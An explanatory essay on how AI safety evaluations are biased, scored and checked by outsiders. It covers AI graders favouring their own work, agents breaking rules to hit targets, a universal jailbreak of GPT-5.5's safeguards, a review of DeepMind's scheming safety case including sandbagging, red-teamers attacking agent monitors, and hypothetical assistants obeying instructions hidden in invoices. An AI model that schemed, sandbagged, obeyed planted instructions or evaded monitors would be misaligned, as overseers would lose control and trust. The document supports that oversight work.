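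Telling a model explicitly that the work was its own had little effect. The bias came mainly from the work's position in the conversation, so a developer can avoid most of it by moving the work to a new conversation. But a developer can miss the bias entirely if it tests its reviewer only on a fixed set of other models' programs. Khullar and colleagues measured how often a reviewer rated a working program above a broken one. The reviewer did so 99% of the time with programs that another model had written, even in the follow-up format, but only 89% of the time with its own programs when it wrote and rated them in the same reply.

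Self-judging distorted the results much less in *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2025). The benchmark put agents under pressure to break rules to hit a target, and a panel of four models, which were also among the agents tested, scored the runs. Excluding each judge's verdicts on its own runs changed 6 of 318 decisions and no model's rank.

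In all six changes, however, the run counted as safe with the self-judge included and as a violation without it. The effect was small partly because the score was the panel's median, which limited the influence of one lenient judge among four. The other judges found 101 violations by the panel's own members, and the self-judges missed 10 of them. A developer that relied on one model to judge itself could therefore have missed about a tenth of these violations. The judges also read the runs as separate transcripts, the format Khullar and colleagues found safer. No person checked the scores, so an error that all four judges shared would not show up.

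### Corrections inside the company

Evaluators should write down their predictions before the test. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) proposes a checklist for reporting evaluations, in which testers register their hypotheses, methods, decision rules and expected results after building the evaluation and before running it. Each evaluator should make their predictions alone, before the team talks, so that people who think differently do not all copy the lead evaluator's estimate.

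*Safety Under Scaffolding* calls registration of this kind "virtually non-existent in AI safety evaluation", but it can be done. In *Calibrated Evidence Inference With a Small, Permissively Licensed Open Model*, Li (2026) registered pass criteria for a small model and amended them before the released version had made any test predictions. Li also disclosed that the test data had already been used to evaluate an earlier version, and that those results informed three design choices for the released one. This disclosure lets readers treat the final scores with suitable caution.

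Writing predictions down does not make them better. In *The Little Scientist* (2026), an AI agent had to predict a score range for each new program. A third or more of the results fell outside the predicted range, even for programs that were good enough to keep, and the agent's ranges never improved during a run. Removing the predictions did not harm its work. People may learn more from their mistakes than this agent did, but only if someone shows them those mistakes.

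Next, the company should set its thresholds in advance. It might decide that one unapproved payment in 300 three-day runs will delay the launch, and that a faked payment counts as a failure. Otherwise, the evaluators can later argue that the payment was a special case. GPT-5.4's laboratory score crossed the warning level under only one way of counting refusals, which shows that a result can depend on the counting rule.

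Thresholds can also stop evaluators from treating an inconclusive test as reassuring. *Safety Under Scaffolding* set a margin of two percentage points in advance and would call two results equivalent only if the data ruled out a larger difference. Suppose a new version of the assistant has an error rate 0.5 points higher than the old one's, with a plausible range from 3 points lower to 4 points higher. An evaluator could truthfully report "no significant difference", but the two-point rule would require her to report that the test was too small to tell whether the versions were equivalent.

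Graders should be blind to which version they are grading and which result the developer wants. The developer can remove version names from the transcripts, mix old and new runs, and add 20 runs with known failures without telling the graders. If the graders catch only 12 of the 20, the developer can roughly estimate what share of failures they miss elsewhere. An AI grader should see each run in a new conversation and should not grade its own work.

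The company should then pay a team to refute the safety case. Barrett and colleagues recommend challengers from both inside and outside the developer whose explicit goal is to find flaws. Their pay should depend on the flaws they establish, not on whether the system launches. The challengers will raise more doubts than anyone can investigate, so Barrett and colleagues suggest ranking the doubts by how likely each is to be right, how much it would weaken the safety case, and how much work it would take to resolve.

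Kaddour and colleagues tried something similar with their AI reviewers by telling them to look for bugs before giving an estimate. This reduced overconfidence by up to 15 percentage points. But GPT's estimates fell by about the same amount for working and broken programs, so they were no better at distinguishing the two. Gemini's and Claude's estimates fell more for broken programs than for working ones, though the samples were too small to rule out chance. Human challengers can also lower confidence indiscriminately. If they object equally to every claim in the assistant's safety case, their objections don't help the manager decide which claim to worry about.

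### Scoring the predictions

When the results are in, the company compares them with the predictions. Suppose the lead evaluator and a colleague each gave a probability for five failures.

| Failure | Lead evaluator | Colleague | Did it happen? |
|---|---|---|---|
| An unapproved payment in 300 three-day runs | 1% | 40% | Yes |
| A payment above £500 | 1% | 5% | No |
| Obeying an instruction hidden in a Polish invoice | 5% | 50% | Yes |
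| Misreading more than 5% of scanned invoices | 10% | 30% | No |
| A help-desk wait of over ten minutes with 300 copies | 5% | 20% | No |

The Brier score is the average of (p − o)², where p is the stated probability and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and one who is always certain and always wrong scores 1. The lead evaluator's score is

(0.99² + 0.01² + 0.95² + 0.10² + 0.05²) / 5 ≈ 0.38,

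and her colleague's is

(0.60² + 0.05² + 0.50² + 0.30² + 0.20²) / 5 ≈ 0.15.

A person who knew nothing and said 50% every time would have scored 0.25, which is better than the lead evaluator's score. She did slightly better than her colleague on the three failures that did not happen, but lost far more on the two that did. If her probabilities had been right and the events independent, two or more failures would have happened only about 1.6% of the time. That is enough to question her next estimate, though five predictions are too few to say how far to adjust it.

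The Brier score is poorly suited to very rare failures because it barely distinguishes between small probabilities. If a failure happens, a forecaster who gave it 1% gets a penalty of 0.98, and one who gave it 0.001%, a probability a thousand times lower, gets almost exactly 1. A logarithmic score, −log p, gives them penalties of 4.6 and 11.5. Williams and colleagues used a score of this kind for their registered comparisons.

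Scoring evaluators on their predictions can also discourage thorough testing, because an evaluator who has predicted that the assistant will pass can improve her score by testing it less. The company should therefore set the amount of testing in advance or have different people predict and test.

Once the company has a few dozen scored predictions, it can use them to correct new ones. If 10% of the failures that the lead evaluator rated 1% likely have happened, the manager should read her next 1% as roughly 10%. This correction works only for similar questions. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) warns that people who are well calibrated on short, precise questions may be badly calibrated on long, vague ones. A good record of predicting test results therefore gives only limited support to a forecast about customers. The company should score that forecast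 too, by counting the unapproved payments at the end of the first month.

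## What changes when outsiders examine the same claims

Even after the manager has corrected the lead evaluator's 1% figure, it is still the company's opinion of its own product. A large customer may want someone outside the company to check it, since the company's evaluators have reasons to be overconfident. If the outsiders get a different answer, the company may have been wrong, or the two teams may have tested different things.

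### A fair comparison

Suppose the company reports that experts attacked the assistant's repaired filter for 60 hours without a breach, and an outside team then gets money out of the dummy account in ten hours. The outsiders may have attacked last month's version of the assistant. They may have switched off the £500 limit, spent ten times as much on computing, or counted a payment that a staff member would have stopped. A fair comparison uses the same model version, safeguards, budget and question. If any of these differs, the outsiders' result may still be more useful, but it doesn't show whether the company's result was right.

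A fair comparison confirms a claim if outsiders get about the same answer, narrows it if the claim holds with less confidence or under fewer conditions, for instance only for English invoices, and overturns it if the claim is false as stated. Sometimes outsiders cannot check a claim because they lack the right version of the system, the records or a clear definition. Readers can easily mistake such a claim for a confirmed one because nobody has contradicted it.

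### The Epic sepsis model

The best-known case is a model that warned hospital staff when a patient might be developing sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Epic, the hospital records software company that supplied it, reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (Wong et al., 2021) tested the model on more than 38,000 hospital stays at the University of Michigan and found an AUC of 0.63.

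AUC, or "area under the curve", refers to a curve that plots the share of sepsis cases a model catches against the share of patients without sepsis it wrongly flags, as the alert threshold is loosened. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis gets a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. Random guessing would give an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect model would have an AUC of 1. In 100 such pairs, the model gave the patient with sepsis the higher score about 80 times according to Epic and 63 times according to Michigan.

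At an alert threshold within Epic's recommended range, the model would have flagged 18% of all stays and missed two-thirds of the sepsis cases. Only 12% of the flagged patients had sepsis, so staff would have had to check about eight flagged patients to find one case.

The two AUCs measure slightly different things. Wong and colleagues gave each hospital stay a single score, the highest one before sepsis began. When they instead tested whether a score predicted sepsis within the next 4 to 24 hours, the AUC was between 0.72 and 0.76, which just reaches the bottom of Epic's range. They also used a different definition of sepsis, and Epic objected that hospitals are supposed to tune the model before using it. The gap between 0.63 and 0.83 therefore reflects differences in both patients and methods.

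Later studies mostly supported the outsiders. Lyons and colleagues (2023) tested the model at nine hospitals in one network and found AUCs from 0.55 to 0.73. Kamran and colleagues (2024), again at Michigan, found an AUC of 0.62 when they counted only predictions made before a patient met the criteria for sepsis. The model did about as well as chance when they counted only predictions made before doctors began acting on a suspicion of sepsis, so it had apparently learned a good deal from the doctors' own behaviour. A model with a modest AUC can still help if it prompts staff to check on a patient. In a randomised trial in an emergency department, Tarabichi and colleagues (2022) found that patients received antibiotics about 40 minutes sooner when staff saw the model's alerts.

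Epic's figure may have been accurate for the hospitals it used, but outsiders showed that it was not a reliable guide to what other hospitals could expect. Epic has since revised the model, so these numbers apply to an older version.

### GPT-5.5's safeguards

AISI found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5's cybersecurity safeguards in six hours, but a configuration fault kept it from checking OpenAI's repair. According to *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026), an issue of the AI policy newsletter Transformer, OpenAI said that its own external red-teaming campaigns had confirmed the repair and that the launch configuration blocked every verified high-severity cyber jailbreak.

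AISI's finding was decisive for the version AISI attacked, since OpenAI changed the safeguards in response. AISI could not check the claim about the released version. OpenAI's evidence for that claim concerns known jailbreaks, and the twelve defences that Nasr and colleagues broke had also done well against known attacks.

An 18-hour retest in which experts found nothing would have been fairly good evidence that the repair made the attack harder. If the attack still took six hours on average, with a constant chance of success per hour, experts would find nothing in 18 hours only 5% of the time. The six-hour figure is imprecise, though, because it comes from one success. If the true average were 100 hours, a team would still succeed within six hours about 6% of the time.

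The newsletter Transformer concluded that the public had only OpenAI's word that GPT-5.5 was safe to release. That is a fair conclusion about the final safeguards, though the newsletter acknowledged that they might be robust and that OpenAI also monitors users and bans accounts. AISI's test was still useful without the retest, because OpenAI would presumably have released the weaker safeguards if AISI had not tested them.

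*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) recommends that outside findings state the assumptions they depend on and lapse automatically when those assumptions no longer hold. Under that rule, AISI's six-hour finding would have lapsed the day OpenAI changed the safeguards, with no other finding to replace it.

### Google DeepMind's safety case

Outsiders can also examine the argument a developer builds on its results. In 2025, Google DeepMind argued in a published safety case that Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by scheming, which means secretly pursuing goals its developers did not intend. In the outline of the argument below, S stands for stealth at the level of the most skilled humans, and A stands for situational awareness, a model's understanding of what it is and where it is running.

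1. To cause severe harm by scheming, a model needs both S and A.
2. Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks S or lacks A.
3. Therefore it cannot cause severe harm by scheming.

The conclusion follows if both premises are true. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) describes how six reviewers examined the premises over three months, each working about a day a week, or roughly four person-months. They worked mainly from published documents. Google DeepMind clarified its main claim before they started and could comment on a draft near the end.

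The reviewers could not work out exactly what the claim covered. The safety case does not define "severe harm". It does not specify whether "the model" includes tools and long-term memory, or whether "internal deployment" means use by a few teams or by all of Google's roughly 185,000 employees. The reviewers also could not tell whether the document had informed the decision to release Gemini 2.5 or was only a research exercise.

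The reviewers' most important objection was to the first premise. Google DeepMind had argued that ordinary oversight stops all but the most skilled employees from doing severe harm, so a model under similar oversight would need similar skill at hiding. The reviewers found only a short paragraph supporting this and offered two counterexamples in which nobody hid anything. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. In 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital installed faulty code that sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes and lost the firm over $460 million.

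These examples weaken the premise but don't refute it. The reviewers set the threshold for severe harm at losses above $1 billion, 100 to 1,000 deaths, or thousands of casualties in one incident. CrowdStrike's update exceeds it, with estimated losses of at least $2 billion in the United Kingdom alone, but Knight Capital's losses were less than half the required amount. Google DeepMind has elsewhere described severe harm as incidents that "significantly harm humanity", and perhaps neither example would qualify. Both were also accidents, but they show that one bad change can get past ordinary controls, so a scheming model might need to disguise only one change as a mistake. That probably takes some stealth, though perhaps much less than the best humans have.

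On the second premise, the reviewers judged that the tests moderately supported the narrow claim that the model did not reliably show these abilities on the tasks Google DeepMind had designed. They found weak support for the broader claim that the model lacked the abilities in real use. Among other gaps, the safety case did not rule out sandbagging.

The review therefore narrowed the claim. It did not show that Gemini 2.5 Pro could scheme, and it describes no new tests of the model. The reviewers set out to show that the system was unsafe, to counter the developer's optimism, so the length of their list of objections is a poor measure of how wrong the safety case was. Some objections concern format, and a few emails might have settled others. The reviewers write that the gaps reflect the state of the field and are not specific to Google DeepMind.

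### METR's review of a risk report

Outsiders can also agree with a conclusion but find the evidence for it inadequate. In a February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research and development. The worry is that a model able to do research by itself could rapidly produce more dangerous technology, including better AI. METR (2026) reviewed that section of the report and agreed that the risk was very low, but judged that the report's evidence was not enough to establish this.

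Opus 4.6 did so well on most of Anthropic's tests of autonomous work that Anthropic could no longer use them to rule anything out. It relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees instead. The key question was whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools. Anthropic reported that none of the 16 believed it could.

METR reviewed the survey in detail. The lowest answer employees could choose was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)", so someone who thought the chance was 40% would tick the same box as someone who thought it was 0.1%. Sixteen such answers do not show that the risk is very low. Employees also read in the survey's opening line that it was a main input for ruling a danger level in or out, and the key question appeared in a table about abilities "we don't expect to see".

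Anthropic contacted the five of the 16 who had at first given a higher answer, and reported that they had misread the threshold or become more doubtful on reflection. It did not follow up in the same way with employees who had given the lowest answer, so a mistake in the reassuring direction would have stayed in the data. METR saw only summaries of these conversations and had no reason to think Anthropic had pressed anyone hard. But one of the five never directly answered the question afterwards, and Anthropic counted that person as a no, when the accurate result was fifteen answers below 50% and one missing.

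METR also objected to drawing the conclusion from the survey. Humans might still set the direction of research while AI systems do all the engineering, experiments and analysis. That falls short of full automation but could speed up AI progress enough to create the same dangers.

The updated version, METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), accounts for corrections that METR expected Anthropic to make. It rates five of the report's main claims. METR agreed with four and was uncertain about the fifth, that ruling out full automation is enough to call the risk low for now. METR also found significant problems with the reasoning behind three of the five.

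METR therefore confirmed the conclusion, but largely on other evidence, namely its own tests and the months Opus 4.6 had been in public use without a credible report of it automating a dangerous field. Anthropic did not have those months of experience in February. METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion based on the original report alone, so its agreement is not evidence that Anthropic's confidence was justified at the time.

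METR was more satisfied with Anthropic's sabotage risk report. Its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) found the evidence generally clear, with some places where more analysis would help. For the later model Mythos 5, Anthropic wrote that METR's external testing was consistent with its own conclusion about automated research. That statement is the developer's summary of METR's work rather than a confirmation from METR itself. Anthropic misstated one of the 16 survey answers it summarized, which is a good reason to read METR's own account.

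### Rivals testing each other

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran some of their internal safety tests on each other's public models. Each company relaxed some external safeguards for the other so that filters would not interrupt the tests. They published the results in August.

OpenAI found that Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 refused up to 70% of the questions in its tests of factual accuracy. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini refused far less often but gave more wrong answers. The Claude models did well when instructions from different sources conflicted, but they resisted jailbreaks less well than o3 and o4-mini. Anthropic found that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 helped with simulated misuse, such as planning an attack, much more readily than its own models did. It judged that o3 behaved at least as well as its own models overall.

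The praise for o3 deserves some weight because it came from a competitor, which had a commercial reason to find fault. But the two companies may have wanted to stay on good terms, and each knew the other was writing a report too.

The exchange still did not check the developers' claims, because neither company tried to reproduce a number the other had published. Anthropic and OpenAI could each compare GPT-4.1 with Claude on their own tests, but nobody compared two testers' results for the same model on the same test. The misuse results also came from models with fewer safeguards than ordinary customers would encounter. Each company understood its own models better and had developed its tests while working on them. This could favour its own models if it knew how to get good behaviour from them, or the other company's models if it had built its tests around its own models' known weaknesses.

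The exchange therefore fits none of the four verdicts, but it added findings about each company's models that the public could not otherwise have compared. Brief visits by independent testers have had a similar benefit. According to METR's *Updates*, a METR employee spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's systems for monitoring agents inside the company and discovered several new weaknesses. Later in 2026, another METR employee and one from Redwood Research spent three weeks doing the same at OpenAI and also succeeded.

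### When outsiders disagree with each other

Outside organisations can get very different results for the same model, so an outside result is not automatically the right one. *Evaluation Cards*, which collects more than 100,000 published test results, reports that Hugging Face gave Llama 3.2 a score of 20.9% on MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge and reasoning, while Arcadia Impact gave it 61.8%. If a developer had claimed 40%, the claim would have looked inflated against the first score and modest against the second.

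Llama 3.2 is a family of models of very different sizes, and *Evaluation Cards* doesn't specify which one each organisation tested. They may have tested two different models under one name, which would break the first condition of a fair comparison. The published details often don't settle such questions. Of the 5,079 MMLU-Pro results in the collection, 98% lack the setting for how random the model's answers are, the limit on their length, or both.

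It is hard to say how common such disagreements are, partly because only one party has reported a score for 98.2% of the combinations of model and benchmark in the collection. On MMLU-Pro, more than one organisation reported on 166 models, and the scores diverged by more than the project's 5% threshold for only six. Across all benchmarks, scores diverged by more than the threshold in 94 of 181 groups of results from several organisations. The threshold does not account for chance. If two honest testers each ask a model a different set of 100 questions and its true score is 80%, their results will differ by at least five points more than a third of the time.

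Repeating a test from its published instructions does not always show whether the original result was right. *Every Eval Ever* (2026) reran three models on fourteen benchmarks from HELM, a public collection of tests and results, and compared the scores item by item. Some answers were empty or cut short, and some differences were random. On one benchmark, the official run and the rerun selected different examples even though both followed the same instructions. The records revealed the discrepancies but did not always show what caused them.

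A tester needs item-by-item results to check a claim that two models perform equally well. Suppose a company releases a smaller, cheaper version of its assistant and announces that it is as good as the original because both handle 900 of 1,000 invoices correctly. The two might fail on the same 100 invoices, or the cheaper one might fail on 100 that the original got right. In the second case, a customer with some of those 100 invoices would not consider the versions equivalent, but the totals are the same in both cases. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (2026) examined 16 sources that made claims of this kind about compressed models. None had published the item-by-item results for the tasks its claim was about, although a file of a few megabytes would usually be enough.

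Developers also often compare their models with rivals without testing both the same way. *The novelty exposed* (Türkoğlu, 2026) used language models to analyse 40 technical reports on open-weight models. Only eight reports included results from rerunning the rival models under the same setup, and 22 included rival scores that were partly or entirely copied from elsewhere. Eight included a third-party evaluation. If a developer copies a rival's score of 20.9% and measures its own model at 50%, the large apparent lead could disappear when someone tests both models the same way.

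### The arithmetic of a second evaluator

Suppose the assistant has 100 flaws of some kind, and its makers' evaluators miss 30% of them. An outside team, just as skilled, also misses 30%. If the two teams' errors are independent, the share of flaws that both miss is

0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09.

The outsiders find 21 of the 30 flaws that the developer missed, which leaves nine.

But both teams may read the same papers, use the same attack programs and rely on the same AI model to review the logs. Suppose the second team misses 80% of what the first team missed. Then both miss

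0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24,

so the outsiders find only six new flaws and leave 24. The second team is no less skilled than before, and still misses 30% of flaws overall. It just finds mostly the flaws that the company already knew about.

A weaker tester who works differently can therefore be a better choice. A team that misses half of all flaws, but whose misses are independent of the developer's, would leave 0.3 × 0.5 = 15% undiscovered. Any independent team that misses fewer than 80% of flaws would improve on the 24%. The assistant's makers may learn more from a retired fraud investigator who has never used a language model than from a second group of machine-learning engineers.

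Agreement between similar teams can also lead them to underestimate how many flaws remain. Ecologists estimate an animal population by marking and releasing some animals, then counting how many marked ones appear in a second catch. Testers can do the same with flaws. If two teams find a and b flaws, with c in common, the estimated total is ab/c. In this example, independent teams each find 70 flaws and share 49, so the estimate is 4,900/49 = 100, which is correct. The similar teams also find 70 each but share 64, so their estimate is 4,900/64, or about 77. Together they have found 76 different flaws, so they would conclude that about one remains, when there are 24.

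The same applies when neither team finds anything. Suppose there was a 30% chance before testing that the assistant had a particular serious fault, and that each team would find it 70% of the time if it existed. A clean result from the first team lowers the chance to about 11%. A second clean result lowers it to about 4% if the second team is independent, but only to about 9% if it is the similar team. A customer who gives two clean reports the same weight in both cases would be wrong about the remaining risk by more than a factor of two.

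No source discussed here measures how often a real developer's evaluators and an outside team miss the same flaws, so the 80% figure is invented. A company could estimate the true figure by planting 50 known flaws in a copy of the assistant and counting how many each team misses and how many both miss. The estimate would apply only to flaws like the planted ones.

### What the published cases leave out

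None of the published comparisons meets all four conditions for a fair one.

| Case | Main difference between the developer's work and the outsiders' | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Epic's sepsis model | Patients, definition of sepsis and method of scoring | Overturned as a guide to other hospitals |
| GPT-5.5's released safeguards | AISI did not get a correctly configured version to retest | Impossible to check |
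| Google DeepMind's safety case | Reviewers had to supply their own definition of severe harm | Narrowed |
| Anthropic's claim about automated research | METR had its own tests and months of public use | Conclusion confirmed, original evidence found inadequate |
| OpenAI–Anthropic exchange | Each company used its own tests, with some safeguards relaxed | No shared claim to judge |

These cases are also not a random sample, since they are well known partly because the outsiders found a problem. Suppose outsiders check 100 claims, overturn ten and confirm 90. If nine of the overturned claims and nine of the confirmed ones are published, half of the published cases will be failures, although the true rate is 10%.

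Publication can also favour developers. Brundage and colleagues note that developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of assessments that use non-public information. Anthropic, for example, could have vetoed METR's review, although the review was published without redactions. Outsiders don't know how many reviews at other companies stopped before publication.

Some of the outsiders' influence can't be seen in the final documents, because developers correct claims before or after publishing them. METR's advice on gpt-oss led OpenAI to fix a test that had overstated performance, and the final paper shows only the corrected figure. METR also dropped a significant criticism from its updated review of Anthropic's report because it expected Anthropic to correct the count. Someone comparing only the final documents would count both cases as agreement.

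For these reasons, the cases cannot show how much more, in general, a claim should be trusted after an outsider has examined it. They do show that outside examination sometimes changes the answer, in ways ranging from a new jailbreak to a missing survey response.

In a better study, several developers would register claims before any outsider had examined them, stating the exact system version, safeguards, budget and scoring rule for each. They would also agree in advance to publication whatever the result. Researchers would then pick claims at random to examine.

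The study would also need a control group, because outsiders probably find some problems simply by being the second team to look. METR's employee found new weaknesses in three weeks at Anthropic, but a fresh team of Anthropic's own staff might have found some of them too. The researchers could assign each claim at random to an outside team or a new internal team, giving both the same hours and access. They would record how often each team confirmed, narrowed or overturned a claim, how many planted flaws it found that the original evaluators had missed, and how many of its objections were mistaken. They would also follow the systems after release, since a later incident could show that both teams had been wrong.

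If internal teams narrowed or overturned 20% of claims and outside teams 40%, the study would need about 80 claims in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The major developers probably don't make 160 headline safety claims in a year, but a single system card contains dozens of smaller ones, and the researchers could start with those.

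## What makes an outside evaluation independent

A large customer agrees to buy an AI office assistant if an outside firm tests it first. The developer sends a report, titled "independent assessment", in which the firm found no serious faults. The customer asks to see the contract and learns that the developer chose the questions, gave the firm three days, paid it, and could have blocked the report. The firm may have done honest, skilled work, but the customer cannot tell what it would have found with more time, or whether the developer would have let it publish bad news.

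Almost any outside test can be called "independent", so it makes more sense to check the conditions of the evaluation one by one. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026), a paper led by the research organisation GovAI, gives the most systematic list of these conditions: what evaluators may examine, how they gather information, how long they stay, when they come, what terms bind them, what they publish, and who hears about serious findings. A problem with any of these can weaken a result without being visible in the published report.

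### Questions, access and time

A developer that chooses which claims an outside evaluator tests can get a good report without hiding anything. Suppose the developer has published ten safety claims, two of them false. If the evaluator picks five at random, there is a 78% chance that at least one is false. If the developer picks the five it feels surest about, the evaluator may well confirm all five and write an accurate report that misses both false claims.

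Evaluators can also judge only the data they see. The rule of three works only for a random sample, so if the developer selects 3,000 runs without failures, those runs put no upper limit on the failure rate in the rest. When METR and Redwood Research investigated the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, they asked OpenAI how it had compiled the data they were reading and requested a more complete set of transcripts. Charnock and colleagues recommend that developers give evaluators any further information they request, or a specific reason for refusing.

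Evaluators can also learn from employees, who know which alerts everybody ignores. A developer that picks the interviewees can steer evaluators towards people who don't know about such problems or won't discuss them.

A short evaluation favours the developer, because the faults that are quick to find are usually the ones it has already fixed. Advance notice also helps the developer. If it knows that the evaluators are coming in March, it can clear its backlog of unread alerts in February. Unannounced visits would prevent this, and Charnock and colleagues list them as an option, but they mainly recommend continuous assessment. If the developer releases a new version of its assistant every month, a six-week review covers two or three versions and leaves nine or ten a year unexamined.

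### Payment and other business

According to OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), the company offers to pay all its outside assessors, some of them decline, and payment never depends on the results. Separating payment from results removes the most direct pressure to report favorably, but an evaluator who hopes for another contract still has a reason to be lenient, even if nobody mentions it.

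A firm's other business can influence its review more than the fee does. Suppose the firm earns £50,000 for the review and £2 million a year for installing the assistant in its clients' offices. A bad report could cost it 40 times the fee every year. The engineers who do the tests might never think about this, but their managers decide who does the review and how long it takes. Evidence on sponsored medical studies suggests that careful methods may not remove this influence.

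### Publication and serious findings

OpenAI's 2025 page includes excerpts from its contracts with outside testers. One requires testers to get OpenAI's written approval before they publish. Another defines confidential information to include the testers' own work and the terms of the agreement, so testers might be unable to tell the public what they had agreed not to publish. OpenAI says it reviews publications for confidentiality and factual accuracy, and several testers have published detailed reports after this review.

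A right of approval does most damage if a developer can use it to try again. Suppose, as before, that there is a 30% chance the assistant has a serious fault, and that an outside team would find it 70% of the time. A clean report from one team lowers the chance of a fault to about 11%. Now suppose the makers can suppress a bad report and hire another team, up to three in all, and that the teams' errors are independent. The chance that a faulty assistant gets a clean report from one of them is

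1 − 0.7³ ≈ 0.66.

When the customer receives a clean report, the chance that the assistant is faulty is therefore

(0.3 × 0.66) / (0.3 × 0.66 + 0.7) ≈ 22%.

The clean report looks the same in both cases, but the remaining risk is twice as high. If the makers had to announce every review when it began, the customer would at least notice that two earlier reports were never published.

Charnock and colleagues want evaluators to publish detailed reports at least once a quarter and to keep editorial control. The developer could redact sensitive information, and the evaluators would say whether the redactions affected their conclusions. But the paper suggests that exit clauses could let developers withdraw from an evaluation before publication, to ease their fears about their reputations. Such a clause would allow the same kind of suppression as in the example.

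Serious findings also have to reach someone who can act on them quickly. Suppose the firm discovers in its first week that the assistant sometimes pays invoices twice. If its only contact is the manager responsible for the launch, customers may go on losing money until the final report. Charnock and colleagues recommend making one senior employee accountable for the response and taking serious or unresolved concerns to the board or a similar body. As the practice matures, the worst cases should go to a government body if no one else has dealt with them.

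### Four forms of access

Outside evaluators often give up some independence to get deeper access. A researcher who buys the assistant with her own money can choose her own questions and needs no approval for her conclusions, but she sees only what customers see. To see more, she needs the developer's permission, which comes with conditions.

| Form | What it could establish about the assistant | What it could miss |
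|---|---|---|
| Testing through an interface | Whether an instruction hidden in an invoice leads to a payment | How the makers monitor it and use it themselves |
| Testing a model without safeguards | Whether it can empty an account if nothing stops it | Whether the safeguards would stop it |
| Document review | Whether the makers' evidence supports their claims | Anything the documents leave out |
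| Embedded assessment | Whether staff read the alerts and act on them | Anything outside the agreed scope |

Most outside evaluators of leading AI systems have sent queries through an interface to a version of the model before its release. OpenAI has also given some evaluators models with fewer safeguards and let others read the model's written reasoning, which helped them identify deliberate underperformance. For gpt-oss, OpenAI asked outsiders to review its methods instead, because few organisations could have repeated such expensive training.

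None of these forms shows much about how a developer uses its own models internally. That risk depends on which permissions the company's agents have, what its monitors watch and whether anyone investigates the alarms. A developer could build a replica of its systems for remote evaluators, but the evaluators would struggle to verify that it matched the original, which keeps changing. Working on site can also be more secure, since remote evaluators need login details that could be stolen. Inspectors already work on site in nuclear power, banking and meat production.

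### The first pilots

In March 2026, a METR employee spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's agent monitoring, in the first embedded assessment of a leading AI developer. METR thought one of the weaknesses it found would have been very hard to spot without specific knowledge of the company's infrastructure. But the employee tested only some of the monitoring, and a single visit could not establish how well it would work after later changes.

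The Hugging Face investigation was the second. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that two METR employees and a researcher from another nonprofit at first had only two days on site. OpenAI invited them back twice, for a total of six days. Even if all three were there every day, that is 18 days of work, about the same as one person's three weeks at Anthropic. They could not query the model involved or look directly at the infrastructure data. They had so much material that they left much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than a human researcher's.

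METR and Redwood tested OpenAI's monitoring system from 21 July to 11 August, with deeper access but restrictive publication terms. They could consult internal code, documents and some technical staff. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that OpenAI received 61 pages of findings while the public got a broad summary. OpenAI could redact sensitive information, and the evaluators could not independently disclose the redactions. OpenAI said it had patched every flaw that affected its working safeguards, but the evaluators had not verified this. Readers of the summary therefore cannot tell how much is missing or whether the repairs work. METR and Redwood said they expected greater transparency in future.

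### Anthropic's choice of Accenture

On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to admitting embedded evaluators. OpenAI's Sam Altman promised "employee-like access" the same day. Six days later, Anthropic named Accenture to do the work, with Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, in charge.

According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), embedded evaluators will have access comparable to an employee's. They will be able to watch models in training, follow release decisions, speak to staff and verify that the company keeps its safety commitments. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years. But Anthropic acknowledged that many details remained open and that no standards existed for what evaluators should see or how they should report it.

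Anthropic pays Accenture directly for its work, and Accenture also does other business with Anthropic. Anthropic said it was paying directly because the work was urgent, and that in the long term the money should come from pooled or government sources, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*.

On the day of the announcement, more than 100 AI researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, published a letter on the minimum conditions for independence. They wrote that AI companies should not own or govern their evaluators, do other significant business with them, or pay them according to what they find. A flat fee would meet these conditions. Accenture's other dealings with Anthropic seem to break the second condition, unless they are too small to count as significant.

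Anthropic defends its choice of Accenture by saying the firm knows how businesses use AI, which a research nonprofit may not. The deal is also not exclusive. ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture “embedded evaluator” partnership* quotes a promise to announce other evaluators within weeks. One candidate, METR, was in talks to take part using its own money.

David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, and others question METR's independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff. METR replies that it takes no funding from AI companies or their executives. That addresses the concern about money, but personal ties are harder to rule out by contract, especially in a field where so many people have worked together.

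### OpenAI's four agreements

OpenAI announced its assessors on 16 November, in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Each has a different task.

| Assessor | What it will examine | An important limit |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice | OpenAI chooses which staff it may talk to |
| METR | Misbehaviour during OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | The first phase covers only that run |
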